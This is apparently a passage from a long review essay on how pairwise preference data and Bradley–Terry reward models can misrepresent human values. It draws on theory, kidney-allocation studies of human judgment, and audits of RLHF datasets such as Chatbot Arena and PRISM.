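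If attention were the same for every pair, it would only stretch or shrink all the scores. Uneven attention can put answers in the wrong order. In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Let e be a small number. The log odds are e for A over B, e for A over C, and 5e for B over C, because the flaw in C is much easier to see next to B. Every majority is correct. When all the votes are close to even, fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to matching each answer's total log odds against its opponents. Fix C's score at 0, and call the other two scores a and b:

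- For A, (a − b) + a = e + e, so 2a − b = 2e.
- For B, (b − a) + b = −e + 5e, so 2b − a = 4e.

The solution is a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3, so B ranks above A. As in the wasps' nest example, this happens because B gets credit for a lopsided win over a weak opponent. Xing found that the reversal also occurs when e is 0.4, which corresponds to votes of 60%, 60% and 88%.

No set of scores can produce the log odds in this example. They add up to e + 5e − e = 5e around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, whereas score differences around a loop always add up to zero. This gives a test for whether a single score can represent a set of votes, and Xing reports that votes from the Chatbot Arena website fail it slightly.

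A more flexible reward model would not recover the true values either. Xing proves that, if each pair of answers can have its own default, any values are compatible with any set of votes, because one can choose the values first and then set each default to fit the votes. Without defaults, the direction of each majority is reliable, but the size of each gap is still unknown. The result with defaults is less worrying in practice because it allows a separate, arbitrary bias for every pair, while real biases have some regularity. Developers can, for example, randomize the order of the answers or measure how much annotators favor length.

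Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Assuming no default, identifying the better of two answers with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least about 3.2 / (attention² × gap²) labels. With a gap of 1, that is about 81 labels if attention is 0.2 and about 8,100 if it is 0.02. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough. Because a tenfold drop in attention requires a hundred times more labels, getting annotators to look more carefully may be cheaper than hiring more of them.

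Xing suggests recording how long each choice takes. In an existing experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Individual choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but response times revealed a little. It is unclear whether this carries over to choosing between two long answers about heart disease, since a quick choice might also mean that the annotator skimmed.

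### Perfect rankings and imperfect policies

If annotators noticed everything and never made mistakes, these problems would in one respect get worse. The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better one answer is than another from how often annotators choose the worse one, so annotators who always chose the better answer would reveal only the order.

Knowing the order of the answers is enough to find the best policy if the policy can give the best answer to every prompt. But a policy has limited capacity, so it has to treat many prompts alike. Suppose it must choose between answering directly and double-checking its work. Direct answers are better by 1 point on nine prompts out of ten, because they are shorter, and worse by 50 points on the tenth, because they contain a serious mistake. Double-checking is better by 4.1 points on average, yet it loses 90% of the comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal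 Preferences* (2025) proves that no method that uses only rankings can always pick the best feasible model, because rankings do not measure how much a loss on one prompt matters relative to a gain on another. Training makes such tradeoffs anyway. The paper tracked 100 test comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization, and the fit to some of them got steadily worse throughout the run.

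Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how large the loss can be. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed collection of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which prompts. The model can't distinguish every prompt from every other. They prove that for any such model, and any training method that uses only rankings, there is some objective on which the best achievable performance exceeds the trained model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free rankings of every pair of strategies on every prompt. It doesn't require annotators to disagree, because the conflict is between prompts.

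Annotators' mistakes can help if they follow the usual Bradley–Terry formula exactly, because developers can then infer the difference in value between two options from how often annotators choose the worse one. But Zhao and colleagues note that developers can't verify that the mistakes follow this formula. They also prove that large losses are still possible under a different version of the formula, in which the odds are the ratio of the two values themselves. If Xing is right about attention, the usual formula is wrong in just the cases where a large difference is hard to see.

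Zhao and colleagues think that the problem mostly affects cautious strategies, which do well overall but lose many individual comparisons. To test this, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and generated two correct answers to each, one of which checked its own steps. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, preferred the more direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. The experiment was small and used one AI annotator, but the preference is easy to understand, because checking looks like padding when both answers are right.

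Adding a few numerical scores largely fixes the problem in theory. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor, using a number of scores that grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Annotators might supply these scores by flagging especially bad answers or saying how strongly they prefer one answer to another. However, the scores would have to reflect real value, and nobody knows how best to collect them.

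### Majorities, cycles and pooled evidence

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why the method works so well in practice despite such flaws. They attribute this to each pair of answers usually getting only one label, which makes an answer's average win rate the share of its comparisons that it wins. An answer that beats all the others must then come first, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the scores will reproduce it. Standard training therefore ranks every pair as the majority does whenever the majority preferences form a consistent ranking.

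However, each of these "majorities" is a single vote. If each pair in the wasps' nest example gets one randomly drawn label, there is a 36% chance that A beats both others and comes first, a 40% chance that B comes first, and a 24% chance that the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. The scores reproduce the labels, but the labels depend on chance. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. If it treats a thousand questions about wasps alike, it is effectively fitting the 60–40 split again, and the Borda result applies again.

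Developers could collect several labels for each pair and train on the majority choice. Xiao and colleagues prove that this method ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, so an answer that beats all the others always comes first. The method would cost considerably more, and in the wasps' nest example it would choose the gasoline, which beats both alternatives 60 to 40. Majority rule is an odd standard when the votes come from different considerations within one value system, because it gives a slight inconvenience the same weight as a serious burn.

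Other researchers have dropped the single score. A general preference model takes two answers and predicts which one an annotator will prefer, so it can represent cycles. Cycles can arise even within one person's judgment. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for kindness, and C, A, B for brevity, and an annotator comparing two answers picks the one that is better on more of these criteria. The annotator will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Methods such as Nash learning from human feedback use a preference model to train a policy to produce a mixture of answers that no rival beats more than half the time. In this example, the policy would give each answer a third of the time.

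In Xing's example, a general preference model would do better than a single score because A beats both B and C, so the policy would choose A. But the policy would also choose the gasoline, for the same reason. Xing points out that representing people's choices more accurately does not show that those choices reflect their values.

The extra flexibility also makes preferences harder to estimate. With a single score, every comparison that involves an answer helps to estimate its value. A general preference model with no further restrictions has to learn each pair separately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares the two in a toy problem where a single score does describe the preferences. The guaranteed limit on the error is larger for the general model by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of answers. With 100 answers and ten labels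 per pair, the paper's formulas guarantee with 95% confidence that the single score's predicted probabilities are within 0.13 of the truth. For the general model the figure is 0.78, which guarantees almost nothing. These are upper limits rather than measured errors, and the toy problem favors the single score by construction. The same tradeoff applies to additive models and models with interactions, because the simpler model learns more from each comparison but more comparisons can't correct its simplifying assumption.

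Developers could also let annotators say that neither answer is better because each wins on something important. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add this as a fourth label, alongside better, worse and equally good, and learn a separate score for each objective. This would let Sartre's student answer honestly, but it makes learning harder. The chance of an "incomparable" label should be high when one option is much faster but less safe, or much slower but safer, and lower in between, where the options are equal. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their requirements has a convex training loss, meaning a single valley with one lowest point, so training may settle on a solution that is not the best one. Developers also have to decide in advance how many objectives there are.

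### What pretraining changes

Most of these theorems describe a learner that starts with no knowledge of human values. The counting argument treats every ranking of the 1,024 cases as possible, and the Borda theorem lets the learner assign any score to any answer. A reward model, however, starts as a language model trained on a great deal of text about subjects such as medicine and manners, so it may represent the fact that false reassurance can harm a patient before it is trained on any comparisons.

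Pretraining could greatly reduce the amount of comparison data needed. If it had narrowed the possibilities to a million value systems, 20 well-chosen, error-free comparisons could in principle identify the right one, even if all million contained many interactions. The theorems don't establish whether pretraining achieves this, because they don't describe what a language model has learned. Zhao and colleagues' result does cover pretrained models, but it shows only that a bad objective exists for each model, not that human values are such an objective. A pretrained model may also be able to infer some hidden context from the wording of a prompt, such as whether the user is a child.

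Prior knowledge has the most influence where the comparisons provide no information. If annotators consistently prefer the wrong answer because they miss the same flaw each time, enough of their comparisons will push the scores in the wrong direction, regardless of where training began. If the comparisons fit several value systems equally well, the result depends on which one the network learns most easily.

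## Studies of people judging cases with many factors

The mathematical results mostly assume that annotators never err, or that their errors follow a known formula. Economists and psychologists have tested how people actually choose when several factors conflict. Much of their evidence comes from asking participants either to choose between phone plans, where the cheaper plan is the right answer, or to decide which of two patients should get a donated kidney, where nobody can look up the right answer.

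### Tradeoffs make choices less consistent

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, which they updated in October 2026, propose a measure of how easy two options are to compare:

ratio = difference in overall value / sum of the differences in value on each attribute

Both parts of the ratio use absolute values. If one option is at least as good on every attribute, nothing cancels out and the ratio is 1. If large advantages and disadvantages almost cancel out, the ratio is close to 0.

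Suppose options have three equally important attributes. Option Y scores 3, 15 and 5, for a total of 23. Option X scores 10, 7 and 9, for a total of 26. X is better by 3, and the differences on the separate attributes are 7, 8 and 4, which add up to 19. Dividing the first number by the second gives a ratio of 3/19, or about 0.16. Option Z scores 3, 14 and 9, which also totals 26, but it differs from Y by only 0, 1 and 4, so the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. The measure predicts that people will find it easier to see that Z is better than Y than that X is. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the two comparisons will be equally easy, because the gap in total value is 3 in both.

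In the phone-plan experiment, each plan had two to four kinds of fee. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and could earn a bonus based on how much money they saved. Shubatt and Yang also ran an experiment on payments at different dates and analyzed existing data on gambles. Participants in the two new experiments made 50 choices each, with 10 of the problems repeated, for a total of more than 66,000 decisions.

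Across the three kinds of choice, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated problem when the tradeoffs were most complex than when they were simplest. For phone plans, the rate rose from about 5% to more than 20%. A straight line fitted to the phone-plan results implies that people pick the wrong plan 6% of the time at a ratio of 1 and 32% of the time at a ratio of 0. The typical response time rises from about 12 seconds to 20. Once the researchers accounted for the ratio, the amount of money at stake made no measurable difference to any of these results.

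On that line, people would wrongly choose Y over X 28% of the time, but Y over Z only 16%. A Bradley–Terry model would infer score gaps of about 0.9 and 1.6, although the true gaps are equal. A reward model trained on such choices would therefore underestimate differences in value where the tradeoffs are largest. Xing's attention model allows for the same distortion, but the ratio also predicts which pairs will show it.

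People were inconsistent about the phone plans even though the plans could all be compared by total cost. Inconsistency alone is therefore weak evidence that someone's values can't be weighed against each other.

Asking for ratings instead of choices may make things worse. Most people prefer a 94% chance of $4.75 to a 19% chance of $23.50, yet they put a higher price on the second gamble. Shubatt and Yang explain that a long shot is hard to compare with a sure sum, so people's valuations move toward the middle of the possible range. For the long shot, that middle is well above the average payout. In their experiment, participants valued the riskier gambles more highly in dollars, but when they stated what chance of winning $24 would be just as good, they valued the safer gambles more highly, in line with their direct choices.

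This favors pairwise comparisons, which are noisy but not biased in Shubatt and Yang's model. It is also a reason for caution about the numerical scores that Zhao and colleagues would add to preference data, because an annotator who rates a long answer with good and bad parts might also drift toward the middle of the scale, though these experiments didn't test that.

### The same question on different days

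*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give consistent answers about who should get a kidney. Participants recruited online judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognize. The researchers designed three of these to be easy and three to be controversial. In the larger of two studies, they listed five features of each patient: the years of life a transplant would add, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and level of obesity. They analyzed responses from the 52 of 82 participants who had answered at least half the questions.

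Stability was the share of the time that a person gave their own more common answer, so it can't be lower than 50%. Average stability was at least 99% on the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six. In the smaller study, with 19 participants, only one pair turned out to be controversial, and stability on it was 90%.

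In one controversial pair, one patient had a dependent and 10 years of life to gain, and the other had no dependents and 20 years to gain. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, and average stability was 86%. Two answers from different people would therefore match about half the time, and two answers from the same person about three-quarters of the time. So at most about half of the disagreement can come from people changing their own answers, and the rest reflects lasting differences between people.

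Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability. On that pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. The number of features on which the patients differed doesn't explain it either. One of the easy pairs also differed on all five, but four of them favored the same patient, and stability was 99%. The best predictor was how close the two patients' scores were under an additive model fitted to that person's choices. People are therefore least reliable on close calls, which, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, are also the most useful for learning someone's weights.

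The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. For a simulated person who always followed the same rule, the figure was 89%, so roughly half of the mismatch came from too little data rather than from people changing how they decided.

Some unstable answers may come from people who would rather not choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups to decide which of two patients should get a kidney in 15 cases, and allowed only one group to flip a coin instead. That group flipped the coin 30% of the time, chose the more popular patient 62% of the time, and chose the other patient 8% of the time. The group that had to choose picked the more popular patient 83% of the time.

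If the two groups were otherwise alike, these numbers imply that the people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. They would have split evenly if people flipped coins only when two patients seemed equally deserving. Instead, they leaned one way but preferred not to act on it, and a forced choice doesn't record that reluctance. McElfresh and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for it, including that each patient has a stronger claim in some respect and that people don't want to "play god".

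AI annotators' answers seem to vary much less than people's. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that 17% of people's answers to a set of kidney allocation decisions favored the less popular patient, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of the answers from eight language models released in 2024 and 2025. The models also weighed the patients' features differently from people, and rarely chose to flip a coin when that was an option. A developer who used one of these models as an annotator would get nearly unanimous labels on cases where people disagree.

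### How people simplify a hard case

Choices alone don't show how people reach them, so Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, said which features should count, and then explained their decisions about three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs came from the stability study's controversial cases.

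Before deciding, most participants dropped the features they thought irrelevant, which usually included working hours. Some also ignored small differences. One participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by years of life instead. The same participant treated having one dependent the same as having two, because a child who loses a parent suffers enormously in either case.

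A single feature often decided a participant's choice, but participants disagreed about which one. For the same pair of patients, one participant chose based on the years of life gained and another based on time on the waiting list. Others gave each patient points. Most said that assigning weights to features described their approach well, but they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more.

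Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way. For example, some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Some participants also made the weight of one feature depend on another. Two said that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another cared about waiting time, but would still put someone with one year to live ahead of someone who had waited ten years.

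Some remarks of this kind can be explained without an interaction. One participant reported giving waiting time more weight in a pair whose other features were similar. An additive value system explains this equally well, because even with fixed weights, waiting time would decide more choices when the other differences are small.

Ignoring small differences can make a person's choices circular. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only when the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and consider three patients:

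- A would gain 10 years and has two dependents.
- B would gain 14 years and has one dependent.
- C would gain 18 years and has none.

The rule picks A over B and B over C because the years in each pair are close, so it goes by dependents. But it picks C over A because C's 18 years are well above A's 10. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. Treating two dependents like one doesn't cause this problem, because it only changes how much each patient's own dependents add to that patient's score.

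Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty. Two revised their view of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had called working hours irrelevant but later used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. A survey that asked these people for one quick choice could have recorded a view they would have dropped a few minutes later.

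### Models that learn a person's rules

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model around these habits. It works in two stages:

1. It converts each feature of a patient into points, using a rule learned from one person's choices. The rule can be a threshold or a curve that levels off, and it can give no points at all for a feature the person ignores.
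2. It adds up each patient's points and compares the totals.

The rules can also depend on another feature, so the model can represent some interactions. For one participant in the stability study, the model learned that the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and that added years of life counted only for patients with no dependents.

The researchers trained a separate model for each of 55 people from the stability study, using 70% of that person's choices, and tested it on the rest. They did the same for five simulated decision-makers that followed the kinds of rules people had described in the interviews. The table shows the average share of choices that each type of model predicted correctly.

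| Model | Smaller study | Larger study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (fixed weights) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was hardly more accurate than fixed weights. People's choices may be close to additive even if their explanations aren't, or the test may have been unable to detect the difference. The pairs were random, so few would have depended on a threshold or an interaction, and people's inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be. Even for the simulated people, whose rules included thresholds, fixed weights predicted 85% of choices.

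As in the chest-pain example, high accuracy across all pairs is therefore a poor test of whether a model has learned how considerations interact.

The two-stage model can't reproduce the circular choices among patients A, B and C either, because it gives each patient a total. Cousins and colleagues say that their assumptions describe how people would ideally decide, and that real decisions sometimes violate them.

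### From listed features to written answers

In all of these experiments, the researchers listed the features and their values, so participants didn't have to notice, for example, that a patient had two dependents. An annotator who compares two long answers about chest pain has to find the claim that matters, work out whether it is true and decide how much it should count. The experiments mainly test the last step, so they can't show how many errors come from the other two, or which considerations annotators would pick out of a long text. The interviews are closer to the annotator's task, because the interviewers asked which features should count before suggesting any, but participants were still thinking about patients in general rather than reading a document.

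The rates of inconsistency may not carry over to annotation either. The participants were mostly members of the public recruited online, and no real patient depended on their answers. Paid annotators who follow detailed guidelines for weeks might become more consistent. Two answers from the same model may also be easier to compare than two very different patients, because they may be alike in most respects. But long answers can differ in dozens of ways, while the kidney studies used at most six features.

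Shubatt and Yang's ratio could in principle predict which pairs of answers annotators will find hard to compare. But to calculate it, a developer would have to know already which attributes matter in each answer and how much each is worth, which is what the developer collects the comparisons to learn.

The interactions people described in the kidney interviews are also milder than the one in the chest-pain example, where inaccuracy turns reassurance from a merit into a fault. Those in the interviews make a feature count for more, for less or not at all. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how reliably people judge cases in which a merit becomes a fault.

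### Errors or values

If annotators use thresholds and ignore small differences, developers have to decide whether a reward model should too. These simplifications may be errors caused by limited time and memory, in which case the model should learn the weights people would use if they had more of both. But they may also be part of what people value, and correcting them would then make the model less faithful to those values.

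The phone plan choices show that some apparent preferences are errors. Participants chose the more expensive plan more often as the tradeoffs grew, even though they knew the goal and had money at stake. A model that averaged out their mistakes would serve them better than one that imitated those mistakes.

The kidney interviews contain better evidence for the other view. The participant who treated one dependent and two dependents alike gave a moral reason. A model that gave the second dependent as much weight as the first would replace that person's judgment. But another participant chose by years of life only after being "in a spot of indecisiveness". The same kind of shortcut can therefore reflect a person's values or just help them finish the task.

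Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should capture people's considered rules, including their heuristics, but not the noise in how they apply them. This seems right, although it is often hard to tell the rules from the noise. If a rule reflects someone's values, we expect them to apply it on different days and stand by it after seeing what it implies. Someone who learned that they had picked A over B, B over C and C over A would probably want to revise at least one of those choices.

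None of these checks is conclusive. People can make the same mistake every day, and when they change their minds during an interview, the later opinion isn't necessarily better. But the checks provide information that a single round of comparisons lacks. To get it, developers would have to repeat questions, show annotators the consequences of their choices or ask them which features matter. Without this information, a reward model with fixed weights will smooth over the thresholds people endorse along with the ones they use to save effort, and a flexible model with enough data will learn both kinds.

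## Audits of human preference datasets

Unlike the data in the kidney studies, a preference dataset has no list of features, so auditors who want to know what influenced the choices must identify the considerations themselves. Some start from a written list of principles, while others use software to look for differences between the chosen and rejected answers. Auditors can also skip the considerations and check only whether the choices fit a single score.

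### Sorting comparisons by principle

Buyl and colleagues study "alignment discretion", the freedom annotators have in deciding which answer is better. The term comes from law, where judges have discretion when principles conflict or don't settle a case. The researchers started from a list of 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up rules for a chatbot with input from the public. These principles include that an AI should be as helpful as possible, should not say racist or sexist things, and should not act as if it is giving official professional advice.

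For each pair of answers and each principle, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which answer followed the principle better. GPT-4o could also reply that neither clearly did or that the principle was irrelevant. The researchers asked in both orders and excluded the few cases in which the order affected the verdict. Each comparison then falls into one of three categories:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors one answer, and none favors the other.
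- **Conflict:** each answer has at least one principle in its favor.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

The researchers applied this to the harmlessness half of Anthropic's public dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Between 15% and 20% of pairs contained a conflict. In one such pair, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé. One reply offers to help fix the résumé, and GPT-4o judged it more helpful and less threatening. The other reply, which the annotator chose, asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it lists, and GPT-4o judged it better for the common good.

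The conflict rate depends on the list of principles. Buyl and colleagues note that more principles, or sharper differences between the answers, would probably produce more conflicts. If the list included accuracy but not reassurance, auditors would record no conflict when comparing a blunt truth with a comforting falsehood.

There are also few examples of conflict between any two principles. The Anthropic test set has 2,354 pairs of responses, so only about 350 to 470 contain a conflict, while 21 principles can be paired in 210 ways. This sample can show roughly which principles tend to take priority, but it is too small to show how that priority changes with the circumstances, which is what a study of interactions needs to measure.

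### When annotators go against the principles

The study calls a choice arbitrary if the principles are in consensus on one answer and the annotator picks the other. Annotators did this in 28.9% of consensus cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the PKU data.

These numbers are high, but "arbitrary" is too strong a word for them. The list has no principle about length, tone or clarity, so an annotator who chose an answer because it was clearer would count as arbitrary whenever a listed principle favored the other answer. Part of the total must also come from ordinary disagreement, like that which OpenAI found among its own annotators.

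The definition also fails to account for interactions, because it assumes that following a principle always counts in an answer's favor. Suppose the list contains only accuracy and reassurance, and an annotator compares the false comfort from the chest-pain example ("It's nothing. Get some rest.") with the empty reply. If the judge finds neither reply accurate, accuracy favors neither, and reassurance favors the false comfort. The principles then have a consensus for the worse reply, so the study's measure would count the annotator's choice as arbitrary if they correctly preferred the empty reply. The 28.9% therefore includes carelessness, missing principles and sound judgments about how considerations combine, and the labels aren't enough to tell them apart.

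### Which principle wins a conflict

Buyl and colleagues define the supremacy of one principle over another as the share of conflicts between them in which the annotator sides with the first. They then give each principle a priority score so that the difference between two scores predicts which principle the annotator will favor. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to principles instead of answers.

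In the Anthropic data, the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty had the highest priority, though no principle took priority in every conflict. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had the lowest priority, as one would expect, since annotators had judged the comparisons for harm.

That last result could arise because the weight of a principle depends on the case, or because annotators have fixed weights and make mistakes. Suppose helpfulness wins half of its conflicts with caution. Annotators might be choosing at random, or they might always put helpfulness first in questions about cooking and never in questions about medicine. The supremacy of helpfulness is 50% either way. Computing it separately for each kind of question would distinguish the two explanations, given enough conflicts of each kind.

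The scores also credit principles that may not have affected the annotator's choice. In one comparison, a user says that some people will always be rich and others poor. GPT-4o judged that the chosen reply better followed five principles, including human equality, human rights and support for marginalized groups, while the rejected reply better followed only the principle against giving professional advice. All five count as having beaten that principle, although the annotator may have cared about just one of them, or may have preferred a statement to a question.

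### Comparing people with reward models and policies

The same measures work for any annotator, including an AI model. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on each dataset, used them to train policies, and compared the priorities of the reward models and policies with those of the human annotators. Their discrepancy measure is essentially the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones, and about 50% on average for unrelated ones.

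| Annotator | Against consensus, Anthropic | Against consensus, PKU | Discrepancy with people, Anthropic | Discrepancy with people, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 policy, before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 policy, after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
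| Mistral policy, before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral policy, after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models reproduced people's priorities fairly well. They went against the consensus somewhat less often than the people whose choices they were trained on, perhaps because training on many choices averages out some mistakes.

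The question annotators are asked matters at least as much. In the PKU data, annotators also judged separately which answer was more helpful and which was safer. Their priorities when judging only safety differed from their general priorities by 32.1%, about twice the discrepancy of either trained reward model.

The policies look much worse, and the researchers conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass on people's priorities. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. RLHF trains a policy to write answers that score well, but in this test the policy had to choose the better of two existing answers. Training hardly changed the results for either policy, and the changes in discrepancy were all smaller than the reported uncertainty. Even before RLHF, the Llama-3 policy went against the consensus in the Anthropic data about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random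 guessing, so the model may have had trouble with the question format.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes a related objection to any audit that uses fixed pairs of answers. A deployed model can ask a clarifying question, refuse, or give a cautious partial answer, and how often it does each is part of how it trades off principles. Observing only its choices between two answers written by other models doesn't reveal those frequencies.

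GPT-4o almost never went against the consensus, but only because its own judgments defined the consensus. Some of those judgments are debatable. When a user asked for help finding a rich man to use for his money, GPT-4o rated a long, mildly disapproving reply as better at protecting free speech than a short one suggesting that the user spend their time differently. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging even one principle takes discretion, so the audit measures people's choices against GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles.

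### Circular votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing's test for a single score checks whether the log odds of the votes add up to zero around every loop of options. It doesn't require a list or a judge. Xing applied it to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing left out ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing then split the log odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared size.

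Chance alone would produce some cycles, since 100 votes give only a rough estimate of a win rate. Xing estimated this effect by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, simulating votes from it 2,000 times and measuring the cyclic part each time. The average was 2.5%, and fewer than one simulation in a hundred reached 4.2%. The excess also appeared with minimums of 50 and 200 votes per pair, so it is probably real.

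A single score is very nearly good enough for predicting these votes. The best one loses only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, out of at most one bit in a vote. Predicting a 50% win rate when the true rate is 53.4% would lose the same amount. After a correction for noise, the loss is about 0.0013 bits, equivalent to a true rate of 52.1%.

The cycles could come from pooling different kinds of prompts rather than from anyone's values. The test compares models, not individual answers, so each win rate combines many prompts and voters. Suppose a third of prompts ask for code, a third for poems and a third for translations. If everyone ranks the models A, B, C on code, B, C, A on poems and C, A, B on translations, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Yet on any one prompt, a single score describes everyone's preferences perfectly. The excess was largest for coding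 prompts. Under Xing's theory of limited attention, this could mean that voters missed important flaws in code, but the data can't confirm it.

The small effect isn't evidence that values are additive either, because values that interact can still produce a consistent ranking. The test also left out ties, which were 31% of the votes, and a tie is the natural vote for someone who thinks each answer is better in some important way.

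### Finding considerations in the data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let the data supply the list. Their method has three steps:

1. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference with about four out of 32 features.
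2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any description that doesn't match the feature.
3. They estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

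In the Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these refusals were appropriate, and the winning answer was often unsafe. In the Anthropic dataset, however, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning in the Reddit data but lowered it in the Anthropic data. These preferences may be coherent within each dataset, but if a developer mixes the datasets without recording where each comparison came from, the setting becomes hidden context, which affects the preferences but is missing from the training data.

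The clearest case of an interaction comes from Community Alignment, a large dataset with annotators in five countries. Answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to be preferred, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. The annotators seem to have disliked irrelevant advice, but a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability in general, even in answers to questions about the environment. Training on more comparisons of the same kind would reinforce this error.

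The researchers also tested whether predictions improve when the effect of an answer's content can depend on the prompt. On an accuracy scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, embeddings of the answers alone scored 0.717 on average, and adding interactions between prompt and answer raised this to 0.726. The gain was larger in the Anthropic data, from 0.647 to 0.674. The average gain may be small because an answer usually reveals what the user asked. It may also be small because, as in the chest-pain example, interactions change the verdict in only a few pairs.

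A dataset can reveal a preference only if the answers annotators choose between differ in the relevant way. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers differed in content, and came from one model that was told to write four answers reflecting diverse values. Movva and colleagues point out that developers can check how answers differ before paying anyone to choose between them. Developers could use the same check to see whether two considerations ever vary independently, because if they don't, no number of choices can show how the two interact.

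### Shared and individual weights

PRISM and Community Alignment also record who made each choice, so researchers can check whether weights that seem to shift really belong to different people. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tried to separate what annotators share from what is individual. They took the internal features of an existing reward model and scored each answer as

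score for a user = features × (shared weights + that user's deviation)

Setting every deviation to zero shows how much the individual part of the model contributes. For 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the full model predicted about 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Removing the deviations changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the measurement error. The deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

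A method that finds no individual differences may just be insensitive, so this one was tested on data with planted differences. In artificial data with 60 invented users, a user's own weights predicted their choices 40 points better than another user's weights did. Adding opposite preferences for two groups of users to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have detected strong individual differences of this form, but it might have missed weaker ones.

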